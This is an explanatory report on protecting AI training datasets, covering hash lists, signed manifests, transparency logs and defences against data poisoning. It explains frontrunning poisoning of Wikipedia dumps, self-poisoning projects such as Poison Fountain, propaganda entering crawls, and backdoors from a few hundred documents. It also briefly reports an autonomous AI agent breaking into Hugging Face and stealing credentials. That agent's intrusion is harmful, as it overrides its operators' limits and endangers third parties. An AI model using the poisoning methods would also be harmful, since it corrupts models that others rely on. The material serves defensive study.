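The law restricts publishing a copy more than making a private one. European Union copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Research organisations may copy works they can lawfully access and keep the copies securely, including to verify their results. Everyone else may copy such works unless the owner has opted out, and may keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires. Neither exception gives a general right to publish the copies online.

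In a current court case that tests these rules, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying one of his pictures while building a dataset. The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed the claim on 10 December 2025 and held that LAION could rely on the research exception, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*. The court also applied the general exception because the photographer's opt-out was not machine-readable, according to Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2 text and data mining under court scrutiny*.

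That decision is not final. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up the appeal in September 2026 and will rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). Even if LAION wins, the ruling would not establish that a publisher may offer a public archive of the images, because LAION published links rather than images.

In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), an adviser to the EU's highest court also took a fairly permissive view of training, in a Hungarian news publisher's case against Google. According to the summary in *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), he concluded that the general exception usually covers training if the developer had lawful access to the works. The opinion too concerns copying for training, which is a different act from republishing the works. It does not bind the court, and Szpunar considered the training questions hypothetical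 in that case.

Privacy law also limits keeping a fixed copy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data deleted in many circumstances, with an exception where deletion would seriously impair research. A publisher that deletes a photograph from its own server cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded from a public archive.

A publisher who cannot share the files can still publish the manifest, or only the Merkle root. Two laboratories with private copies can then compare their roots to confirm that they have the same data, without exchanging any images. An outside auditor can use about a kilobyte of hashes to check any image a laboratory shows them against the root, but would need the private copy to repeat the training.

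## Making sure that the hash list itself is genuine

A hash check compares each file's hash with the one recorded in a list, so an attacker who can rewrite the list can make malicious files pass. Publishers usually keep the hashes beside the data. In a URL list on Hugging Face, for example, the hash is often a column in the same table as the address and caption. Anyone who can upload a new table can add or change addresses and captions and supply a matching hash for every malicious picture, which someone who only buys expired domains cannot do.

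### How attackers get into a publisher's account

Hosting services let programs log in with an access token, a long string that works like a password. People often leave tokens in code or documents by mistake. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes how Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked credentials, searched every public dataset on Hugging Face. The search covered 187 million files and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets.

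Many of these gave access to databases, cloud accounts or messaging services. But 237 were Hugging Face tokens with permission to write, and 70 could administer an organisation's account. A write token normally covers an account's datasets as well as its models, so some of the 237 could very probably have changed a dataset. The number is unclear because Ayrey counts the tokens by permission, not by what each account held. A working token also doesn't show that anyone has misused it.

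Lasso Security, another security company, had found a similar problem in 2023. According to TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models*, the company found exposed tokens with write permission from 655 organisations.

The owner of a leaked token has to cancel it, because datasets get copied and deleting the token from one file leaves it in the others. Ayrey gives the example of a cloud-storage key that someone pasted into a chatbot. The conversation became part of a public dataset, and about 18 copies of the key were online by the time of the scan.

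An attacker can also break into the host. In July 2026, a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's machines, and the intruder then stole credentials and entered several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous AI agent carried out the whole attack. The news site The Record links the agent to OpenAI.

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public datasets. A user who had stored a dataset's hashes outside Hugging Face could have checked that dataset without relying on the company's investigation.

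### A copy of the hashes held by someone else

The simplest remedy is for a second party to keep the hashes too. Carlini and colleagues maintain a backup in Google's cloud storage, separate from the publishers' own pages. An attacker who took over LAION's Hugging Face account would also have to break into Google's storage to change both copies.

For a new dataset, the second party needs only the hash of the manifest. This hash is 64 characters long, so the publisher can print it in the research paper, post it on another website and send it to early users. An attacker with a stolen token can't change copies of the paper that people have already downloaded.

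This remedy works only if the second party obtained the hashes before the attack and kept its own account safe. The two accounts also need different passwords and, ideally, different administrators. If the copies differ, the user cannot tell from the comparison which one is right and has to find a third copy or ask the publisher.

Someone also has to make the comparison, because *img2dataset* does not look for another copy of the list.

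### Signing the manifest

A digital signature lets users check the manifest without finding a second copy of it. The publisher creates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to everyone. The publisher then uses the private key to compute a signature for the manifest. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the manifest, but only someone with the private key can produce a matching signature. One signature protects the whole dataset because the manifest contains the hash of every item.

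The standard `ssh-keygen` program can sign and check the manifest:

```
ssh-keygen -Y sign -f signing_key -n file manifest.txt

ssh-keygen -Y verify -f allowed_signers -I data@example.org \
    -n file -s manifest.txt.sig < manifest.txt
```

The publisher runs the first command, which writes the signature to `manifest.txt.sig`. The user runs the second. The file `allowed_signers` holds the publisher's address and public key.

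Users can then accept the manifest from any source, even a stranger's server, but they still depend on three things:

- **The private key has to stay secret.** If the publisher stores it in the hosting account so that releases happen automatically, someone who takes over the account may be able to sign a false list.
- **The user needs the right public key.** An attacker who controls the dataset's page can replace a key displayed there. In Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verification*, a developer argues that newer signing tools have given up on the problem of distributing keys. A user can reduce the risk by getting the key from another source and keeping it, so that an unexplained change of key at the next release is a warning.
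- **The manifest has to be current.** An old manifest keeps its valid signature. A host could offer the withdrawn 2022 version of a dataset as the latest one, and the signature would still pass. The publisher should therefore put the dataset's name, version number and date inside the signed file, and users should refuse a version older than one they have already seen.

A signature also does not protect users from a dishonest publisher, who can sign two different lists and give them to different users. Users can expose this by comparing their lists with a copy held by a second party.

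### Why few people sign, and what Sigstore changes

Signing has been available for years, but few people use it when it is optional. Hugging Face lets users sign their uploads with the program GPG. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of the models on the site used this feature. Those studies did not cover datasets.

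The Python Package Index, the main source of Python software, also had few signed packages, and users could not verify many of their signatures. It dropped support for these signatures in 2023. Maven Central, the Java repository, requires a signature on every package.

Managing keys is much of the burden, and Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids most of it. Signing a manifest with Sigstore works like this:

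1. The publisher's program creates a pair of keys for this one signature.
2. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as an email account.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate stating that the public key belongs to that account.
4. The program signs the manifest and enters the signature in Rekor, Sigstore's public log.

The user checks that the certificate names the account they expect, so the publisher has no long-term key to protect or distribute. Instead, the user trusts Sigstore's certificates and the security of the login account. An attacker who takes over that account can sign a false manifest, but doing so leaves an entry in Rekor. *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset*, from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), says that software producers should monitor the log for signatures they did not make.

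### Replacing signatures

Publishers should expect to replace their signatures at some point. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say the weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. The statement does not name the affected algorithms, so publishers cannot tell from it whether their own signatures are at risk.

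Replacing a signature takes little work, because the publisher signs the existing manifest again with a new kind of key and nobody has to download or hash the images again. Signatures under ML-DSA, one of the NIST standards, are about 2.4 to 4.6 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common older type. The larger size doesn't matter here because a dataset needs only one signature, not one for each image.

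The publisher should sign the manifest again with a newer type of signature while the old type is still reliable. Once attackers can forge the old type, they can sign an altered manifest and claim that it is years old. Users would then need other evidence of what the manifest originally contained, such as a dated copy held by someone else.

### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a public record that can only grow and that lets anyone check that all users see the same entries. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. Google developed it after attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued such certificates, in 2011. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. Google's Chrome browser has required proof of logging for certificates issued after 30 April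 2018, according to *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019).

Carlini and colleagues propose a similar log for the addresses, captions and hashes in a URL-list dataset, and suggest that snapshot publishers could do the same. They also recommend a public log of downloader releases, because a user who checks every hash still has to trust the program that checks them.

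The log is a Merkle tree, and its operator signs the root each time it adds entries. *TAP* (2022), a paper on verifiable data services, describes two kinds of proof that such a log can provide. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log by giving the neighbouring hashes needed to compute the root from that entry. A user can check one file against a dataset's root in the same way. A consistency proof shows that an older version of the log is the beginning of the current one, so the operator has added entries without changing or removing any.

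The earlier toy rule, which keeps the last three digits of 7*a* + 13*b*, can illustrate a consistency proof. Suppose that a log has four entries with the hashes 412, 187, 655 and 230, and that a user has saved its root, 680. The operator later adds two entries, 904 and 338:

```
                     root 146
                   /          \
         old root 680          722
          /        \          /   \
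       315          575     904   338
      /   \        /   \
    412   187    655   230
```

The new entries combine to 722, because 7 × 904 + 13 × 338 = 10,722. The new root is 146, because 7 × 680 + 13 × 722 = 14,146.

To prove consistency, the operator sends the user the value 722. The user combines it with the saved root and gets 146, which matches the new root. If the operator had changed the second entry from 187 to 188, the new root would be 783, and the user's result would not match. The proof needs a few more values when the older log does not fill a complete tree, but it stays short even for billions of entries.

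### Exposing a publisher who gives out different lists

Suppose that a dishonest publisher, or someone who has taken over its account and keys, wants to give one laboratory a poisoned list and everyone else a clean one. Both lists have valid signatures. But the laboratory's downloader accepts a list only if it comes with an inclusion proof. What happens next depends on how the attacker uses the log:

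- If the poisoned list is not in the log, the downloader rejects it.
- If both lists are in the log, anyone who reads it can see two lists for the same version of the dataset.
- If the log's operator helps the attacker by showing the laboratory a separate log, the laboratory has a different root from everyone else. It will discover this when it compares roots with another user, because no consistency proof can connect the two logs.

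*Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) says that users do not need to trust the log's operator because they can verify everything the log produces. Users can verify the proofs, but one who never compares roots with others could still be looking at a separate log. Some systems therefore use witnesses, independent parties that sign a new root only after checking that it is consistent with the last one they saw. Josefsson says that monitors and witnesses keep Sigstore's dependence on one central log from being a major problem.

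The table shows which attacks users can detect with each measure.

| Protection for the hash list | Attacker takes over the hosting account | Attacker steals the signing key as well | Publisher gives users different lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Copy held by a second party | Yes, if users compare | Yes, if users compare | Yes, if users compare |
| Signed manifest | Yes, if users verify | No | No |
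| Signed manifest in a transparency log | Yes, if users verify | Yes, if the publisher monitors the log | Yes, if someone monitors the log |

A log may reveal an attack too late. If an attacker with a stolen key adds a false list to the log, a user can download the list with a valid proof and start training before the publisher notices the entry. Users could reduce this risk by waiting a few days before accepting a new entry.

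### What to put in the log

The design with the least overhead has one log entry for each release, containing the dataset's name, its version number and the Merkle root of all its records. An auditor can check a single image in two steps, from the image's record to the release's root, then from there to the log's root.

A log could instead have one entry for each image, so outsiders could search it for errors, as Carlini and colleagues wanted. But the log would then permanently keep every address and caption, including links to illegal images like those LAION had to remove.

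A publisher can avoid this by logging only hashes of the records, with random values added so that nobody can guess the contents. *TAP* describes CONIKS, a log of people's public keys that hides its entries in a similar way. With such a log, outsiders can search the records only while the publisher still offers them, so the publisher has to choose between a log that people can search permanently and one that lets it withdraw harmful material.

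### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published in May 2025 with the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other partners. It describes split-view and frontrunning poisoning by name. Besides hashes for all raw files, it recommends that:

- publishers sign the original data with a quantum-resistant signature, and whoever makes a later change signs that too;
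- organisations record changes to their data in a signed, append-only ledger;
- users verify the stored data's certificate before each training run, and stop the run and audit the data if the check fails;
- publishers certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contains no malicious material when they release it.

The ledger would let an organisation trace changes to its own data. The guidance does not recommend that publishers put their lists in a public log, so it offers less protection against a publisher who gives different lists to different users. All of it is advisory, and it is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work.

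NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning also recommends that publishers provide hashes and that downloaders check them. In March 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommended that producers of models and related files publish signed statements about them.

Croissant, a dataset description format from the industry group MLCommons, has a field for the SHA-256 hash of each file. For a dataset distributed as a list of URLs, that file is usually the list itself, so the hash does not cover the images. The description is also normally stored unsigned beside the data, so an attacker can change both. In 2024, Hugging Face's automatically generated Croissant descriptions had a link to a bug report in this field instead of a hash for the repository.

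### What publishers have adopted

Publishers have adopted signing for models more than for datasets. OpenSSF released a standard for signing models in 2025. Its software creates a signed manifest of the model's files, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, have integrated the standard.

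The same method works for any folder of files, and a talk at the SciPy (2025) conference showed how to include datasets in the signed manifest. But Google (2025) described signatures for datasets as a future goal when it announced the signing software in April 2025. Publishers can already sign datasets with the existing tools, though users may have to verify the signatures themselves because common downloaders such as *img2dataset* have no option to do so.

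Transparency logs for datasets have made less progress. *Atlas* (2025) is a research design in which software on a training service signs a record of each dataset and each processing step, then sends it to a log. These records would also cover changes made after download, such as resizing and filtering.

It is unclear whether any public training dataset has such a log in 2026. OpenWALDO, a community project building a shared training corpus, keeps its sources and licences in Git, identifies data by content hash, and requires contributors to add a sign-off, a line of text stating that they have the right to submit the material. But its public overview mentions neither cryptographic signatures nor a transparency log.

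## Why hashes and snapshots do not stop content planted beforehand

A user can check every file against a genuine, signed hash list and still train on poisoned data if a file was already malicious when the publisher hashed it or copied it into a snapshot.

### What a matching hash proves

Let *x* be the file that the publisher hashed, *y* the file that a user downloads later, and *H* the hash function. The user's software accepts *y* exactly when

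*H*(*y*) = *H*(*x*).

With SHA-256, a match means that *y* and *x* are the same file. But the user wants to know whether *y* is harmless, and that conclusion needs a second premise:

1. *y* is the same file as *x*.
2. *x* is harmless.
3. Therefore *y* is harmless.

A matching hash shows that the content has not changed since the publisher computed the hash, but it does not show whether the content was already poisoned by then. Carlini and colleagues' description of the defence assumes it was not, since the publisher computes each hash from data obtained "prior to any attack".

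If content is already false when the dataset's hash is computed, the hash check protects the false version. Suppose a Wikipedia article correctly says that a bridge opened in 1932. At 11:50 a vandal changes the year to 1923, at noon the snapshot program copies the article, and at 12:10 an editor restores the correct year. Every user of that snapshot gets 1923, and the hash matches. A user who replaced the article with the corrected text from the live site would get a mismatch.

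Signatures, transparency logs and second copies of the hash list do not help here, because they would only confirm that everyone has the same wrong year, 1923. The publisher can correct the article in a new version, but somebody has to notice the error first, and anyone who pinned the old version still has the error.

| When the attacker makes the change | Hash check | Pinned copy | Review at the source |
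|---|---|---|---|
| Before the snapshot | Accepts the malicious version and rejects the repaired one | Keeps the malicious version for good | Helps only if reviewers undo the change before the snapshot |
| After the snapshot | Rejects the malicious version | Keeps the original | Repairs the live page, which users of the snapshot do not need |

Hashes still make an attack harder, because the attacker must plant the content before the publisher downloads the page, not just before the user does. The list of pages hasn't been published by then, so the attacker must guess which ones the dataset will include. Wikipedia is an easy guess because so many text datasets use it.

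### Why Wikipedia's snapshots were predictable

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live site, so people who train models on its text use the official dumps. Carlini and colleagues note that English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, and that BERT's developers told others to download the latest dump. Vandalism on the live site therefore affects a model trained on a dump only if the vandalism is present when the dump program copies the article.

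In 2022, when researchers studied English Wikipedia's dumps, an outsider could estimate when a dump would copy a given article. The Wikimedia Foundation started a dump on the 1st and 20th of each month and published live statistics on its progress. Several copies of the dump program ran in parallel, each working through its own block of articles in order of ID number, and their speed was nearly the same from one dump to the next.

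The dump took almost a day to produce, so one article's text might date from the morning and another's from late evening. The dump could include an afternoon edit to the second article and miss a mid-morning edit to the first. An attacker who knew when the dump began still had to predict when it would reach each article.

Carlini and colleagues tested their predictions against the public record of edits, which shows the changes included in each dump. Most predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes. The record does not give the exact time the program copied an article, so the researchers allowed roughly another half hour of uncertainty. They concluded that an attacker could, on average, time an edit to within an hour of the copy.

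### How long malicious edits last

An hour is useful to an attacker only if some edits survive that long. To measure this without vandalising Wikipedia, the researchers took every edit from January 2021 to June 2022 and searched the edit comments for words that editors use when they undo a change. They assumed that each reversion undid the edit just before it, and measured the time between the two.

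| Time since the edit | Share of reversions already made |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about 50% |
| 30 minutes | about 65% |
| 1 hour | about 68% |
| 1 day | about 90% |

Editors who react usually do so very quickly, which is why Wikipedia has a reputation for repairing vandalism within minutes. But about 32% of reversions took more than an hour, and few of the edits that survived the first half hour were reverted in the second. The paper also gives an average reversion time of 2.5 hours, which looks too low, because if a tenth of reversions took more than a day, those alone would add at least 2.4 hours to the average.

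The method can underestimate or overestimate how long vandalism lasts. If vandalism stayed on the page for several edits before anyone removed it, the researchers' assumption makes it look shorter-lived than it was. The figures also leave out false statements that no editor ever noticed. But they include reverts from ordinary disagreements, which editors may take longer to make than reverts of obvious vandalism.

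### The two ways an edit can miss the snapshot

An edit fails if it comes too late, after the program has copied the article. It also fails if it comes too early and an editor undoes it before the program arrives. The chance of success is therefore

P(edit is in the snapshot) = P(edit comes in time) × P(edit survives until the copy).

The earlier an attacker edits a Wikipedia article, the more likely the edit is to be made before the snapshot captures the article, but the more likely it is to be reverted before then. Carlini and colleagues multiplied the probability that an edit is made in time by the probability that it isn't reverted for each article, then averaged the results. They found that with the best timing, at least 6.5% of edits would have entered the English snapshot.

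This is much lower than the 32% of reversions that took over an hour because, when unsure, the researchers assumed the outcome that was worse for the attacker. They counted an edit as too late if it came after the earliest time the program could have copied the article, and as undone in time if editors reverted it before the latest such time.

English Wikipedia had about 6.5 million articles in 2022, so 6.5% is roughly 420,000. No one could poison that many, because it would mean editing every article once within about a day. The 6.5% is easier to interpret as the average chance that a single well-timed edit gets into the snapshot. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to get 250 poisoned articles into one snapshot.

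The calculation leaves out Wikipedia's limits on how fast people can edit and its bans on vandals. Carlini and colleagues say these measures would probably keep an attacker well below the estimate. They also chose the best timing with hindsight, although they think an attacker could approximate it from older dumps. But the calculation allows only one attempt per article, and an attacker who tried again after a reversion would have a better chance.

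The 6.5% is an estimate from public records, not the success rate of an actual attack. The researchers told Wikimedia about the weakness before they published. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) lists the Wikipedia and LAION research among prominent real-world cases of poisoning, but the researchers edited no articles and served no malicious images.

Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement since Wikimedia moved to monthly dumps in January 2026. Wikipedia also makes up less of the training data than it did in BERT's time. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent dataset for language models. Poisoning 6.5% of those articles would affect only about 0.004% of the documents, but that could still be more than the few hundred that are enough for some attacks.

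### Wikipedia in other languages

Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other languages. The share of edits that would have entered the snapshot ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. In 22 of the 35 languages it was higher than in English.

A smaller Wikipedia takes less time to copy, so the prediction's error has less time to grow. It also changes less between dumps, which keeps the program's speed steadier. Results for larger editions, such as Spanish and Italian, were close to those for English.

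A lower figure does not necessarily mean that a language edition is safer. The researchers used the times of edits to estimate when the program copied each article, and these estimates are less certain in editions with few edits. Because the researchers again resolved the uncertainty against the attacker, their figures for Slovak and Slovenian were very small. The study also leaves out German, Chinese and Czech because the researchers could not get the dumps for the dates they needed. None of the researchers was an active Wikipedia contributor in any language, so their lists of words for reversions were probably incomplete.

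Rate limits and bans would lower these figures too. Still, the smaller languages deserve more concern than English because models rely more on Wikipedia for them. Multilingual BERT, for example, was trained only on the 104 largest Wikipedias.

### Pages that nobody repairs

Frontrunning requires good timing only because someone is trying to repair the page. If the attacker owns the website, nobody else can undo the change, so the detection time Δ has no upper limit. The earlier condition for the time of the edit, *h* − Δ ≤ *a* ≤ *h*, then becomes *a* ≤ *h*, so the attacker can plant the content at any time before the snapshot, even years ahead.

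Carlini and colleagues point out that the web as a whole has no equivalent of Wikipedia's editors. Nobody holds a trusted original of every page to compare new copies against. A large change is not suspicious in itself, because owners may completely rewrite their pages at any time.

Some website owners now poison their own pages. The Poison Fountain project, which began in January 2026, gives them links they can hide in their pages to lead AI crawlers to an almost endless stream of faulty material. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that much of it is code with logic errors. The project's website reads, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". At the time, nobody knew how many owners would take part or whether AI companies would filter the material out.

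Ten months later, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a partial answer in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They traced the output of Poison Fountain and two crawler tarpits, programs that trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. They looked up three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit and found 564 distinct documents from them in Common Crawl. One tarpit page had also reached FineWeb, a widely used text dataset made from Common Crawl's archives. Common Crawl may well hold more of these documents, since site owners have no reason to announce that they are taking part.

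The researchers then inspected samples of Poison Fountain's code by hand and found invented facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic in 66.5% of them. They also ran the code through the filters used to select training data for StarCoder2, a code-writing model. The filters passed 93.6% of it, almost the same rate as for real code from GitHub (95.0%).

This is the same problem as with the second premise, but one step earlier in the process. The filters check a file's form, such as its structure and whether it repeats other files, so they cannot distinguish a function that adds where it should subtract from a correct one. A publisher who filtered this code, hashed what remained and signed the list would have followed good practice at every step and would still distribute code that does not work.

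Zhang and colleagues measured whether the material gets into datasets, but did not measure how it affects a model. Souly and colleagues created a backdoor with 250 documents, fewer than the 564 here, but all 250 taught the model the same response to the same phrase. Poison Fountain's errors vary, so they seem more likely to lower a model's general quality, and a few hundred files are probably far too few to do that.

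Data poisoning is also less common than its publicity suggests. Zhang and colleagues identified 3,312 actions against AI in posts from 25 Reddit communities. In the communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, only 4.6% of the actions involved data poisoning.

Image owners can do something similar, which matters more directly for URL-list datasets. Nightshade slightly alters an image so that a model trained on it learns the wrong thing, and people downloaded the program 250,000 times in its first five days. According to research that Zhang and colleagues cite, fewer than 100 such images can corrupt how the image generator Stable Diffusion XL responds to a prompt. Other studies found that simple processing, such as enlarging the image, weakens protective changes of this kind. If an artist posts the altered image before the publisher collects it, the publisher's hash will match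 it.

People who own no website can plant text by commenting on other people's. Graf and colleagues estimate that 0.13% of Common Crawl's pages could carry a planted comment into a training set. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but reaching it would require commenting on every page that allows comments. Advertisements turned out not to work, because the crawler does not save their text.

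Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training, which removes part of the danger. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting destroyed the signal from planted gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived in the new wording.

### Propaganda that crawlers collect

Planted claims are more useful to a propagandist than gibberish, and one network seems to publish mainly for machines to read. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed this group of more than 190 websites, now usually called the Pravda network, which spread pro-Russian material in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers removed the network's sites from their training data, cites a count of 3.6 million articles in 2024.

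The sites mostly republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a research group, inferred from the sites' behavior that the network was meant to influence chatbots more than human readers, and named the tactic "LLM grooming". Hershkovitz reports that the network also placed material in several language editions of Wikipedia.

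Common Crawl has collected some of it. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found about 40,000 pages from the network's main English site in the archive by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). That is a tiny part of an archive that adds around two billion pages with each crawl, but it could matter more for a subject that few other people write about.

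The mix of sources in a snapshot can also shift when some publishers opt out of crawling. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted articles from state media in FineWeb, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% by mid-2025. Much of the later rise came after independent broadcasters asked crawlers not to collect their pages, which cut their page counts several-fold, while those of the controlled outlets changed far less.

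Li and colleagues classified every outlet by its status in 2025, which affects the trend a little. With the 2022 classification, the rise is from 33% to 82%. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, so the change concerns a small part of the data. The share is much larger in some languages. State media supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages, and more than half of those came from controlled outlets.

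### Effects on models

An archived page may never reach a training set, and even if it does, the trained model's outputs may not reflect the page's claims. There is less evidence about what models have learned than about what people have published.

The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. It reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues object in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, used questions designed to get past safety filters, and did not distinguish answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as false.

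In their own test, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeated them from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the disinformation, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the Pravda citations came in answers to narrow questions that reputable media had not covered. The researchers therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which a chatbot finds little except unreliable sources, and see little evidence of grooming.

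Thirteen questions are too few to settle how often chatbots repeat propaganda in general, but the test does give good reason to doubt the 33% figure. The two explanations could also both be true, since a propagandist can choose a subject because nobody else has written about it.

Neither figure is much evidence about training data, because these chatbots can search the web while they answer. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who published a fictitious ranking of reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Developers do not retrain and release a model in a day, so the chatbots must have found the page by searching. Blocking the website would fix that, but a model that had learned the claim in training would still retain it.

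DFRLab avoided the confusion by testing a model without web search, the 405-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers gave the model the opening of a published text and checked whether it could produce the rest.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Article from the Russian broadcaster RT, January 2023 | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
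| "Reliable Russian News", part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
| News sites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms | Pages without the article text | Not reproduced |
| Chinese state broadcaster's press release, spread through Glassbridge sites | Text included | Reproduced almost word for word |
| Main English site of the Pravda network | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Too recent to test |

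Llama evidently trained on the RT article, though perhaps from a copy elsewhere on the web. The thousands of archived pages in the second row left no trace that the test could detect, and Meta's filters may have removed them. Common Crawl did not capture the text of the Glassbridge news sites because its crawler does not run the script that loads it.

DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". For the Pravda network, the evidence shows only that its articles are in the archive, since Llama's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the articles are newer. Even for RT, the test shows only that the model memorised an article, not that it gives RT's view when someone asks about the subject.

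Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, provide the strongest evidence that such text changes models' answers. They searched CulturaX, a multilingual training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for long passages from about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the government had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of the dataset and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

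Commercial chatbots were apparently trained on the same material. Given the first ten words of a 20-word phrase typical of these articles, they produced the other ten 3% to almost 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

To test cause and effect, the researchers further trained an open model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, on different sets of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model almost 80% of the time answered questions in Chinese more favourably to China's government than the original model did. Unscripted state-media articles with the same subjects and dates had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web pages. The wording of the scripted articles therefore had an effect beyond that of their subject or language.

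The same 6,400 articles would probably have less effect in an ordinary training set than they did in the experiment. Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text, and the articles came at the end of its training instead of among trillions of other words. The experiment also does not show that anyone set out to poison a model. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional, a by-product of propaganda written for people, but they warn that governments now have a reason to influence models deliberately.

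This material would also be hard to remove by source. Only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from a known government or news site. A publisher who blocked all those sites before taking a snapshot would still have recorded the other 88%, which had spread to other sites.

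## Reducing the risk before the snapshot: timing, delay and review

Malicious content enters a snapshot only if it is still online when the publisher copies the page. On a site like Wikipedia, where editors repair pages, a publisher can therefore make attacks harder by giving the editors more time. Carlini and colleagues state the aim in terms of *d*, the time for which an attacker's change has to survive before it is safely in the snapshot. If editors notice malicious changes within the detection time Δ, the defence works when

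*d* > Δ.

The researchers suggest that Wikipedia could lengthen *d* by copying the articles in an unpredictable order or by holding each snapshot back while editors check it.

### Copying articles in random order

In 2022, the program that copied English Wikipedia worked through the articles in order of ID number, so an attacker could edit an article shortly before its turn. If the program picked articles at random over 24 hours, the attacker would know only that the copy would happen at some point that day. Carlini and colleagues put the average time to undo vandalism at 2.5 hours. An edit that stays up for 2.5 of the 24 hours has a chance of

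2.5 / 24 ≈ 10%

of being in the snapshot, so random order would stop about 90% of single edits. Spreading the copying over a week would lower the chance to 1.5%, but the articles in one snapshot would then date from different days.

These figures are probably too optimistic, because an average doesn't show the slow reversions. About a tenth of reversions took more than a day, and an edit that lasts all day is certain to be copied. The measured reversion times imply that an edit made just as the copying starts has an 11% to 33% chance of being copied, depending on how quickly editors made the reversions that took between an hour and a day.

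Under the old fixed order, an edit made an hour before the copy had about a one-in-three chance of still being there when the copy was made, so random order may not lower that chance by much. Random order helps most against attackers who can predict the time of the copy more precisely. An attacker who could edit five minutes before the copy would succeed about half the time under a fixed order, and random order makes such precise timing impossible.

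The calculation also assumes one edit per article. An attacker with many accounts can restore the change each time an editor removes it, and ten edits lasting 2.5 hours each would cover the whole day. But repeated vandalism attracts attention, and administrators can restrict who may edit the page.

### Holding the snapshot back

The other proposal leaves the order of copying alone and adds a waiting period, *T*:

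1. The publisher copies each article at time *h* but does not release the copy.
2. Editors continue to repair the live site as usual.
3. The publisher applies to the stored copy any reversions that trusted editors make during the waiting period.
4. The publisher releases the corrected snapshot at time *h* + *T*.

If the attacker edits at time *a*, editors now have *h* − *a* + *T* to undo the change, instead of *h* − *a*. In the earlier bridge example, a one-day wait would let the publisher apply the editor's 12:10 correction to the noon copy and release the right year.

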